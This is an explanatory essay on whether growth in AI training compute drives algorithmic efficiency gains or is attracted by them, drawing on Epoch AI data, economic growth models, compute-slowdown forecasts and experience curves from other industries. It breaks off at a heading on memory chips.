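# Does compute growth cause algorithmic progress in AI, or does algorithmic progress attract compute?

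## What grows together, and what might cause what

Developers build modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, by training neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers so that the network's output more closely fits a body of text, images or other data. Specialists measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. A model's training compute is the number of these operations in the training run that produces it.

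Since about 2010, developers have increased the compute in their training runs several-fold each year. Over the same period, they have found ways to reach a given level of performance with less and less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Either trend could be contributing to the other. Growing compute budgets may help researchers find better methods, or the promise of better methods may persuade investors to pay for more compute. The answer matters to governments that hope to slow or steer AI through chips and data centres. A limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress if compute produces it, but might not if compute merely follows it.

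### How fast each quantity has grown

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and companies. Epoch had measured growth in training compute at about 4 times a year for 2010 to 2022, and its later study of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, recommended "4 to 5 times a year" as the summary of recent growth. Its later regression over 428 notable models gives 4.7 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.3 to 5.2, though Epoch's headline figure for the same data is 4.4. Epoch puts the training compute of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at 5 × 10^26, about a billion times as much.

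According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6x a year in 2023, but has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5x a year.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from growth in spending. By Epoch's figures, training costs grow 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5 times, so compute grows a little over 5 times a year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates a lower total of 3.5 times a year, with spending growing 2.6 times and hardware performance per dollar 1.35 times. It attributes part of the faster historical trend to training runs getting longer. The role of spending matters for causation because people choose how much to spend with some belief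 about what the money will buy.

Staff numbers have risen too. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use Epoch AI's data to estimate that total staff at leading companies grew 2 to 3 times a year over 2023 to 2025. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a LessWrong post, gives annual growth of 1.7 times for OpenAI and 3 times for Anthropic, based on Epoch's counts, and 1.4 times for Google DeepMind. None of these figures counts only researchers. Epoch AI warns that OpenAI's total includes many support workers whose counterparts at Google may not appear in the figure for Google's AI division. In a separate analysis of job postings, Epoch AI found openings shifting towards technical roles that help clients deploy AI, so total headcount may overstate the growth in research effort.

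Algorithmic progress is the least certain of the three series, but most estimates put it at several times a year.

### What the terms measure

Training compute covers only the final run. Companies also use experimental compute for trials, failed attempts and research runs that never become a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%.

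Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, so efficiency doubles when the compute needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly a factor of 2.5 per year. Training time is an imperfect measure of compute, since code that keeps the chips busier shortens training without reducing the number of operations.

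The corresponding measure for a single improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reports that switching from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, gave a gain of 6.3 at a scale of 10^15 FLOP. A developer who switched at that scale could match the old performance with less than a sixth of the compute, or use the same compute to reach a performance that would previously have required 6.3 times as much.

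That imagined larger budget is called effective compute, and it equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold.

Nobody observes efficiency directly, which complicates any causal claim. Analysts usually infer it as the rise in capability that training compute does not explain, so overestimating compute growth means underestimating efficiency gains, and vice versa. Most estimates also count better data as efficiency. Redwood Research objects that this combines two different things. Code that filters web text better behaves like an algorithm, but a company that buys data, or pays many people to build practice tasks for its models, is accumulating something closer to capital. If analysts count such purchases as algorithmic progress, spending more raises measured efficiency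 even when the algorithms have not improved.

### How larger inputs could raise efficiency

On the input-driven reading, growth in compute, data and staff causes the efficiency gains. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) assumes something similar when it describes AI companies as "continually improving their technology by scaling up compute and labor inputs". Growth in these inputs could raise efficiency in four ways, which use different kinds of compute.

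Compute growth could cause algorithmic progress by allowing more experiments. A researcher proposes a change, trains one model with it and another without it, and keeps the change if it helps. More chips let a company run more of these trials, or run them closer to the size of the final model, and more staff give it more changes to try. This channel depends on the compute used for experiments, so a company could benefit fully from it even if its released models stayed the same size.

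Larger runs can also produce gains that barely exist at small scale. In the comparison that Ho reports, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, although neither design changed. A developer who adopts an improvement like this and keeps enlarging its runs will record rising efficiency for years from a single idea. Ho concludes that rapid measured progress may partly reflect rapid scaling, with little further invention. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many methods that work well at large scale because they expected large scale and had little reason to look for anything else. Economists call this directed technical change. If it happened here, growth in compute would have influenced which improvements exist as well as how much they raise efficiency.

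Compute growth can also lead to algorithmic progress through learning-by-doing, which is improvement that comes from operating something. Engineers who train a model for months on thousands of chips learn which settings become unstable at that scale, or when to abandon a faltering run. These problems may never arise in a small trial. Only some of these lessons improve algorithmic efficiency, because it depends on the number of operations needed, not the price of each one.

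Finally, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. The small model can then reach a given performance with much less compute of its own. Its efficiency figure leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, which may belong to another company. Compute at the frontier could therefore raise the efficiency of developers who own very little compute themselves.

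### How expected efficiency could raise inputs

In the expectation-driven reading, causation runs the other way, and efficiency gains, whether achieved or expected, attract spending on compute, data and staff. If better methods will make a billion dollars of computing yield a much more capable product next year, spending the billion now looks like a better investment. Cunningham and colleagues include such a loop in their economic model, in which more capable systems raise a company's revenue, which pays for more compute. They also observe that AI companies finance their budgets largely from investors' expectations, because current revenue falls short.

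According to Epoch AI, rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world total. This is only weak evidence that efficiency attracts compute, because larger training runs, better products and good marketing also bring in revenue. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that computing costs are falling as chips and software become more efficient, but usage is growing even faster, so total spending is rising. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption. Whether efficiency raises or lowers compute use depends on demand. A developer content with today's performance would respond to an efficiency gain by renting fewer chips.

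Compute growth and algorithmic progress could each cause the other, forming a loop. It's also possible that neither causes the other and something else drives both. General enthusiasm for AI is the obvious candidate. Epoch AI records a surge in computing capacity after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The same excitement could have drawn talented people into the field, and their ideas could have raised efficiency even if the new chips had contributed nothing. Steady growth alone could also explain the correlation, since any two quantities that grow at steady rates will correlate almost perfectly, whatever the reasons for their growth.

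### Two worlds with one history

Two hypothetical worlds show the difficulty precisely. In the budget world, a public fund quadruples the compute available to AI developers every year, whatever the results. Developers use compute to find better methods, and efficiency equals the square root of compute. A 1 per cent increase in compute therefore causes an increase of about 0.5 per cent in efficiency, so the elasticity of efficiency with respect to compute is one half.

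In the ideas world, mathematicians double algorithmic efficiency every year using only pen and paper. Investors respond by setting the compute budget at the square of efficiency. Efficiency affects compute with an elasticity of 2, but compute has no effect on efficiency.

The second and third columns below give the history that both worlds share. The last two give efficiency if an outside authority freezes compute at its year-2 level.

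| Year | Compute, both worlds | Efficiency, both worlds | Efficiency after the freeze, budget world | Efficiency after the freeze, ideas world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Before any freeze, plotting the logarithm of efficiency against the logarithm of compute gives a straight line with slope one half in both worlds. That slope is the causal effect of compute in the budget world, but in the ideas world it is only the inverse of the investors' rule, and compute has no causal effect on efficiency. More years of data would not help distinguish the two worlds, since each new year falls on the same line.

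Asking which series moved first doesn't help either. Suppose investors in the ideas world foresee next year's doubling of efficiency and order their chips twelve months early. Compute then rises before efficiency, just as it would if compute were the cause, even though the expected efficiency gain is the only reason it rose.

### Changing one quantity from outside

The freeze separates the two worlds because it changes compute for a reason unrelated to efficiency. Efficiency stops at 4 in the budget world and keeps doubling in the ideas world. It stops completely only because the rule is so simple; real researchers with a constant supply of chips would presumably keep finding improvements, but more slowly. The reverse test is to give each world an unexpected method that doubles efficiency overnight. Investors in the ideas world then quadruple their compute, while the fund in the budget world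 keeps to its schedule. If compute and efficiency both simply rose with time, changing one would not affect the other in either test, and if each caused the other, it would in both.

A change in compute can test whether compute drives algorithmic progress only if the state of research didn't cause the change. A company that cuts its computing budget because its research has gone stale therefore provides no test. An unforeseen chip shortage comes closer to one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a controlled experiment in which AI companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare the results. They concede that this would be expensive, and propose a cheaper substitute, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the compute, twice the researchers, or both.

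Because of the four channels, the effect of a change in compute also depends on whose compute changes and what it is used for. A cap on the size of training runs would prevent gains that appear only at larger scales, but it would not restrict small experiments. A cut in one company's chips might barely affect that company's algorithmic progress if it learns from another company's models.

Final training runs seem to have grown little for a period after GPT-4's release in 2023, while algorithms kept improving. Redwood Research judged in May 2025 that most progress of the previous two years had come from better algorithms, and noted that few companies had released a model with much more training compute than GPT-4. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. This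 is evidence against the idea that efficiency rises only when the final run grows. It is only weak evidence against the broader input-driven reading, because total compute grew rapidly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in 2023, and that its compute spending is growing 4 times a year and OpenAI's 3 times. Compute for experiments could therefore have grown substantially even if final runs did not. It is also uncertain whether final runs stopped growing, since Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute after 2024 as scarce.

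## Economic models of the two directions

Predicting how much a given increase in experiments should improve efficiency requires a rule that links research effort to its results. Economists developed one in the 1990s to explain why economies become more productive, and several groups have since applied it to AI. Other theories of innovation link the same quantities differently, and some imply that limiting compute would slow algorithmic progress less than this rule predicts.

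### The idea production function

By 1995, many growth models predicted that an economy with a larger research effort would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this prediction did not fit the record of industrialised countries. He proposed a modified model in which research still produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on how fast inputs such as the population grow.

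The core of the model is an equation called the idea production function. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it increases. R is research effort, which combines staff and experimental compute, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace of discovery.

The exponent λ measures how the rate of improvement changes when more people and chips work on the problem at once. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the improvements researchers find in a year. If λ is 0.75, doubling effort yields only 68 per cent more improvements, because teams working in parallel repeat some of each other's work.

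The exponent β describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Old ideas can help researchers find new ones, which economists call "standing on shoulders", or the easy discoveries can run out, which they call "fishing out". Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, θ × R^λ × A^(−β). If β is zero, a constant research effort produces the same percentage gain every year. If β is positive, fishing out dominates, and each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of one-time gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

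Efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if two forces cancel. Call the growth rate of research effort g_R and that of efficiency g_A, both in logarithmic terms, so that a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of about 1.1. Rising effort pushes efficiency growth up in proportion to λ × g_R, while harder ideas pull it down in proportion to β × g_A. Setting the two equal gives:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R

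The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If research effort triples every year, efficiency also triples every year when the return is 1, but grows only 1.7-fold a year when the return is one half. For technology in the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, a return of about 0.3. At that return, research effort growing at 4 per cent a year makes technology grow at about 1.25 per cent a year.

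The equation also gives a more realistic picture of a freeze than the budget world described earlier, where efficiency stopped improving altogether. Suppose λ and β are both 1, efficiency has been tripling every year, and research effort stops growing. Efficiency keeps rising, but by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. It reaches about 2.1 times its starting level after one year, 3.2 times after two and 4.3 times after three, compared with 27 times after three years on the old trend.

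None of this tests whether research effort causes efficiency gains, because the equation assumes it does. In the ideas world, an analyst who used compute to measure research effort would calculate a return of one half, although the true return is zero.

Tadepalli also objects to measuring research effort as a single quantity. If only the total matters, enough first-year computer science students could outdo one of the field's best researchers, which he finds implausible. By the same logic, a developer could replace a capable AI researcher with a large number of weaker copies. In his own model, research consists of many tasks that must all be done, and AI can perform only some of them. Cheaper AI labour then helps less and less, because research still has to wait for the tasks that only humans can do.

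### Learning from production

In Jones's model, someone has to decide to do research and pay for it. Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, had proposed that improvement can come as a by-product of production, without any such decision. Economists such as Robert Solow had treated technical progress as arriving with time. According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, Arrow called such trend projections "a confession of ignorance" and complained that they gave policymakers no variables to act on. He concluded from psychological work on learning that people learn by solving new problems and learn little by repeating old ones. People keep meeting new problems in production, so they keep learning how to improve it.

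Arrow measured experience by cumulative gross investment, or everything producers have spent on new equipment to date. In an AI version, efficiency would equal cumulative compute raised to some power, counting all the compute developers have used to train and run their released models. If the power were 0.3, each doubling of cumulative compute would raise efficiency by 23 per cent. If cumulative compute quadrupled every year, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

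The mechanisms differ, but the formulas are similar. Tadepalli integrates the idea production function over time and shows that A^β rises linearly with accumulated research effort. When λ is 1, efficiency is therefore a power function of cumulative research in the long run, just as it is a power function of cumulative production in Arrow's model. If experimental compute and production compute have grown at similar rates, both models will fit the same history equally well.

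Arrow's and Jones's models make different predictions when compute for experiments diverges from compute for training and running large models. A company that cancelled its experiments but kept training and running large models would continue to improve in Arrow's model and stop improving in Jones's. A laboratory that ran thousands of small trials but never released anything would improve in Jones's model and stop improving in Arrow's. A cap on the largest training runs would therefore slow progress much more in Arrow's model than in Jones's.

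Jovanovic and Rousseau (2002), in *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing*, used Arrow's mechanism to model the rapid improvement of computers as a by-product of their producers' experience. Their model is about hardware, so even if it explains Moore's law correctly, it does not show that training AI models makes algorithms better. It does suggest another route for the loop, since buying more chips could make later chips cheaper, and developers could spend the savings on experiments.

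Some improvements may not follow from experience. *Learning from ‘Learning by Doing’*, a book that builds on Arrow's paper, combines smooth learning tied to investment with separate innovations that arrive at random. Algorithmic progress might have the same structure, with constant small refinements and an occasional large idea such as the Transformer. If large ideas arrived at random, slower compute growth would reduce the refinements but not affect the large ideas. Measured efficiency would then respond only partly to compute, and a few years with unusually many large ideas could hide the response entirely.

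### Which improvements researchers look for

The theory of directed technical change goes back to John Hicks, who suggested in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two opposing forces. A price effect encourages innovations that help with scarce inputs, as Hicks expected. A market size effect favours abundant inputs, because an invention that improves a widely used input has more buyers. The strength of each force depends on how easily one input can replace another.

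In AI, a shortage of compute could encourage algorithmic progress through the price effect, because algorithmic efficiency measures savings in training compute, which developers short of chips would want. A cap on compute could slow research by reducing the number of experiments, but also turn the remaining research towards methods that save compute. Neither Hicks nor Acemoglu estimated how these effects would balance in AI. The theory concerns the direction of research, so it gives no reason to expect that redirected effort would fully replace the lost experiments.

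Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what could happen if researchers had specialised in methods for large training runs. Let T be training compute and A the level of algorithms, and let capability equal T times the smaller of A and T. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 20 adds nothing until the developer buys more compute. Ideas that work only at scale would therefore accumulate unused during a compute freeze.

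They doubt that this would be permanent. If compute stayed scarce, developers would have little reason to invent methods they could not use or test, and might look for ones that make better use of small runs. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent. How long a compute limit kept its full effect would depend on how quickly developers made this change, which is an open question.

### A loop with arrows in both directions

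Cunningham and colleagues combine the input-driven and expectation-driven readings in one framework. They draw AI development as a graph, with arrows from each cause to its effects. Each arrow has an elasticity, and multiplying the elasticities along a path gives the strength of the whole path.

In the *core loop*, more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which help researchers find further efficiency improvements. This loop can operate with a fixed stock of chips. The total response of discovery to efficiency is the strength of this loop plus the direct effect of existing ideas on new ones. If the total exceeds 1, progress speeds up without any outside increase in inputs, which the authors call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, efficiency growth fades unless someone keeps adding staff or compute.

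In the *economic loop*, more capable systems bring in money for more compute. Some of that compute goes to larger training runs, which raise capability directly. The rest goes to experiments and to running AI systems that do research, which raises efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues say the loop applies to single companies as well as whole economies, and is "self-evidently" already operating at the company level.

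An invented example shows how the loops combine:

- A 1 per cent increase in either efficiency or training compute raises capability by 1 per cent.
- A 1 per cent increase in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3 per cent and raises the budget for compute by 0.5 per cent.
- A 1 per cent increase in experimental compute speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent.
- Existing efficiency has no direct effect on discovery.

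The core loop has a strength of 0.3. Spending on training adds 0.5, and spending on experiments adds 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). The total is 1.05, just enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Without the budget response, only the core loop's 0.3 would remain. If experimental compute had no effect on discovery, the total would be 0.8.

In this framework, a purely expectation-driven reading means that the elasticity of discovery with respect to experimental compute is zero, while the elasticity of budgets with respect to capability is not. A purely input-driven reading reverses this. Both elasticities can be positive without circularity because the effects take time. This year's efficiency influences the chips a company orders, and those chips influence next year's efficiency. Testing these readings therefore means measuring both elasticities.

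Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy, also includes both directions. Spending on software research raises software efficiency through an idea production function like Jones's, and the resulting automation makes further investment in AI worthwhile. Investment follows the path that maximizes the value of people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the decision-maker foresees the future perfectly, so spending can rise before the gains that justify it. In an optional extension, the decision-maker is uncertain how much automation a given amount of compute will produce, and updates its beliefs as results arrive. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment.

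*GATE* shows that a consistent economy can contain both effects, but its equations assume both, so its results are not evidence that either one is strong. Empirical data on financing is especially limited. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue is growing around 3x a year, but they have no estimate of how a gain in capability changes the amount investors will pay or lend. They list this among the data they most want companies to release.

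### How strong is the core loop?

For the core loop, Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough calibration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one scale. The calculation has three steps:

1. They take efficiency and research effort to be growing about threefold a year each, which makes the return to research 1.
2. Across published models, index scores rise by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows 2.7-fold, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. One index point therefore takes roughly 15 per cent more effective compute.
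3. With compute fixed, efficiency has to supply that 15 per cent. At a return of 1, this takes 15 per cent more research effort, so each index point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for acceleration to sustain itself.

They then compare this threshold with reported productivity gains. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Anthropic engineers who answered a company survey said that using Claude made them about 4 times as productive. If they had gained nothing from AI at the start of that period, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold of 15 per cent. On these numbers, algorithmic progress would slow down if developers stopped adding staff and compute.

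The 9 per cent figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely exaggerated, and research also needs experiments, so total research output rises by less than the engineers' speed. The survey appeared alongside another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so its fourfold gain may not match the 16 points exactly. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average is.

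The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain. The paper cites an estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9 per cent. Faster growth in research effort lowers the return and raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were growing fivefold a year and efficiency still threefold, the threshold would rise to about 23 per cent.

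Research effort is itself hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth of staff, experimental compute and compute for AI researchers, weighting each by its share of spending. These weights are correct if companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, because each input's share of spending then equals its effect on research. If managers misjudge what helps, the shares reflect only their beliefs. Cunningham and colleagues also lack data on the shares, so they assume threefold growth overall.

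Tadepalli uses a different model and estimates a similar return of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In 49 per cent of his simulations, progress accelerates with fixed compute and staff. Uncertainty about efficiency growth contributes more to the spread than all the other inputs combined. His model leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, so it may overstate how far research could get without more chips.

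Neither calibration shows how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. Both are based on growth rates and assume that research effort produced the efficiency gains, which is false in the ideas world. They also provide little information about compute specifically, since a return of 1 could come from growth in staff, compute or both.

### What a compute slowdown would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a much stronger claim about compute. It measures capability with the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need for the software tasks that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

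Their argument starts with effective compute. If horizon growth g_H is a constant multiple s of growth in effective compute, then:

g_H = s × (g_T + g_A)

where g_T is the growth of training compute. Next they use the idea production function, with experimental compute as the only research input. In the long run, efficiency growth g_A then equals λ/β multiplied by the growth of experimental compute. Finally, they assume that training and experimental compute keep constant shares of the total, so that both grow at the same rate g. Substituting gives:

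g_H = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

Everything in front of g is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of capability.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so in their model slower compute growth must slow both parts of effective compute equally. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable, but adopt it because they find it plausible that compute, not labour, limits progress, and because it keeps the formula simple. The assumption also rules out any acceleration from AI systems that do research on a fixed stock of chips.

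When they add human researchers, using estimates of how much labour and compute each contribute at OpenAI, halving compute growth cuts capability growth by about 45 per cent. Adding researchers changes the result little, largely because they put the growth of OpenAI's staff at only 1.6 times a year, and an input that grows slowly cannot contribute much to growth, however important it is.

They tested one part of the argument, that s is constant, on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, models of different sizes share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizons lengthened with compute along roughly the same straight line, and a single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within each group of results. The line flattened somewhat at the top, though less after they corrected for how efficiently each model had used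 its compute. This supports the link from compute to capability when algorithms stay the same. It does not show whether experimental compute produces better algorithms, which is the step in the argument that turns a partial slowdown into a proportional one.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecasts on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay for these tasks is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because developers make more of the progress towards them after growth has slowed. The flattening is weak evidence that s falls as compute increases. If it does, delays lengthen further, and the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

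The dates depend on a trend that may have changed since. Tadepalli gave a doubling time of four to seven months in October 2026. If the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four, the formula implies that the logarithmic growth rate of compute has risen by 75 per cent. Otherwise, something besides compute, such as AI assistance with research, has sped up progress, and progress is not strictly proportional to compute growth.

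### A worked example

A simple example shows how much depends on the research inputs. Suppose training compute quadruples each year, while experimental compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency each triple. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 12 each year. Now suppose both kinds of compute take twice as long to double. Training compute then doubles each year, and experimental compute grows by a factor of 1.7. Staff numbers still triple, and the return to research is 1.

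| What drives efficiency | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Fall in log growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3x | 12x | none |
| Time alone | 3x | 6x | 28% |
| Staff and experimental compute equally | 2.3x | 4.6x | 39% |
| Experimental compute alone | 1.7x | 3.5x | 50% |

The 28 per cent fall comes entirely from smaller training runs, so a slowdown in compute growth should reduce AI progress even if compute has no influence on algorithms. The dispute about causation concerns the other 22 percentage points. The estimate that includes labour is exactly in the middle of the range here because staff numbers triple and have half the weight. Whitfill and colleagues calculate a fall of 45 per cent, nearer the top of the range, because OpenAI's staff grew more slowly.

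In all the rows, an experiment is equally useful whatever the size of the released models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also considers the possibility that researchers need trials close to the size of the largest models. Progress then depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute. In the example, the number of such trials a developer can run falls by 25 per cent a year before the slowdown and by only 13 per cent a year after it. Slower growth would make useful experiments less scarce, so the loss of algorithmic progress would shrink or even disappear.

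The percentages in the table are also long-run values. When compute growth slows, the stock of experimental compute does not drop, and researchers initially find improvements as fast as before. Efficiency growth then moves gradually to its new rate. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment, the time it takes to close half the remaining gap, "on the order of months", and somewhat longer during a slowdown. For the example, the idea production function implies a half-life of about 9 months if only experimental compute matters and λ is 1, with 90 per cent of the adjustment complete in about 3 years. If λ is one half, both times double. With the values that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses for the whole economy, the half-life would exceed 20 years, because research effort grows much more slowly there.

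The delay makes an actual slowdown harder to interpret. Effective compute growth immediately falls by 28 per cent in every row, because training runs shrink relative to their old trend. After a year, the fall is still 28 per cent if efficiency depends only on time, about 35 per cent if staff and experimental compute count equally, and about 41 per cent if only experimental compute counts. Annual estimates of algorithmic progress are so uncertain that researchers might need several years of slower compute growth to tell these cases apart.

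## Learning-by-doing in other industries

Manufacturers' cost records go back much further than large AI models, and they show unit costs falling as output grows in a wide range of industries. Economists trying to explain this pattern faced the same problem AI researchers face now, because several explanations fit it. Experience may lower costs, lower costs may raise sales, or costs and output may both change over time without affecting each other. These explanations are easier to separate in the few cases where output rose and then fell for reasons that had little to do with cost. AI compute has not yet risen and fallen in this way.

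### Wright's law

In 1936, the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published an article on what determines the cost of airplanes. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, he proposed that the average labour cost of all the airplanes built so far falls predictably as their number rises. Researchers now usually write the rule, known as Wright's law or the experience curve, for the cost of the latest unit:

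y = B × x^(−w)

Here y is unit cost, x is cumulative production and B is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of x multiplies y by 2^(−w), so costs fall faster when w is larger. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) puts Wright's original figure at a 20 per cent saving per doubling, so w is about 0.32. At that rate, if the first airplane took 100,000 hours of labour, the second would take 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200.

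Wright's formula described one model of airplane built in one plant. Later researchers fitted it to whole industries, and even to a product's entire global output, where it is less clear who is learning from whom. In a version for AI, x would be cumulative compute and y would be the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability.

### A curve without any learning

In 1979, Devendra Sahal pointed out that Wright's law can appear even when nobody learns anything from production, as Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* recounts. Suppose cumulative production x grows at a steady rate g, so that x = A × e^(gt), and cost y falls at a steady rate m for reasons unrelated to production, so that y = C × e^(−mt). Eliminating t makes y proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g.

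For AI, suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year and training compute quadruples. The exponent relating efficiency to compute is then ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79. Compute doubles every six months, and over the same period the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by 42 per cent. A plot of the two would therefore show a 42 per cent reduction for each doubling of compute, even if neither affected the other. With Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.4 times a year for training compute, the apparent reduction is 40 per cent. The result is the same for annual and cumulative compute, because after a few years of steady growth both rise at the same rate.

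In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues checked how often industries meet Sahal's conditions. They collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. In almost every case, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the fitted exponent was close to m/g.

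They also compared several formulas by fitting each one to the early part of a record and using it to predict later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls steadily with time regardless of production. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two formulas usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. A forecaster can therefore use either one while growth stays steady, but the choice matters to a government considering a limit on production, because Wright's law predicts that the limit would make costs fall more slowly and Moore's law predicts that it would have no effect.

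Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that included both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but they dropped it from the comparison because its prediction errors were so large and inconsistent. They took this as a sign that learning is hard to separate from other sources of progress.

### Why simple estimates of learning are too high

In most markets, lower prices bring more sales, so costs also affect production. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned that this makes experience curves risky to use in models of energy and climate policy. Lafond and colleagues set out the algebra of his argument.

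Cost falls partly through learning, with a true exponent of b, and partly with time, at a rate of a per year. Demand grows at a rate of d per year on its own, and it also rises by ε per cent whenever cost falls by 1 per cent. If everything grows steadily, plotting cost against experience gives an exponent of:

(a + b × d) / (d + a × ε)

This estimate equals b if a is zero and is usually too high otherwise. Suppose, for example, that a is 3 per cent, d is 5 per cent, b is 0.2 and ε is 1. Production then grows by about 10 per cent a year and cost falls by 5 per cent, with 2 points of that fall due to learning and 3 due to time. Estimating the exponent from the plot attributes all 5 points to learning. The result is 0.5, or a 29 per cent saving per doubling, when the true saving is 13 per cent.

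In AI, b would measure how much compute affects efficiency (input-driven), and ε would measure how much compute responds to efficiency (expectation-driven). A single fitted curve combines both with the effect of time.

Adding time to the regression does not reliably separate its effect from that of cumulative production. Cumulative production is a running total, so ups and downs in output barely change it, and its logarithm usually rises in nearly a straight line over time. Small changes in the data can therefore shift the estimated effect from one variable to the other. Lafond and colleagues note that adding a time trend changed some of Nordhaus's learning estimates by more than a factor of ten.

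### Memory chips

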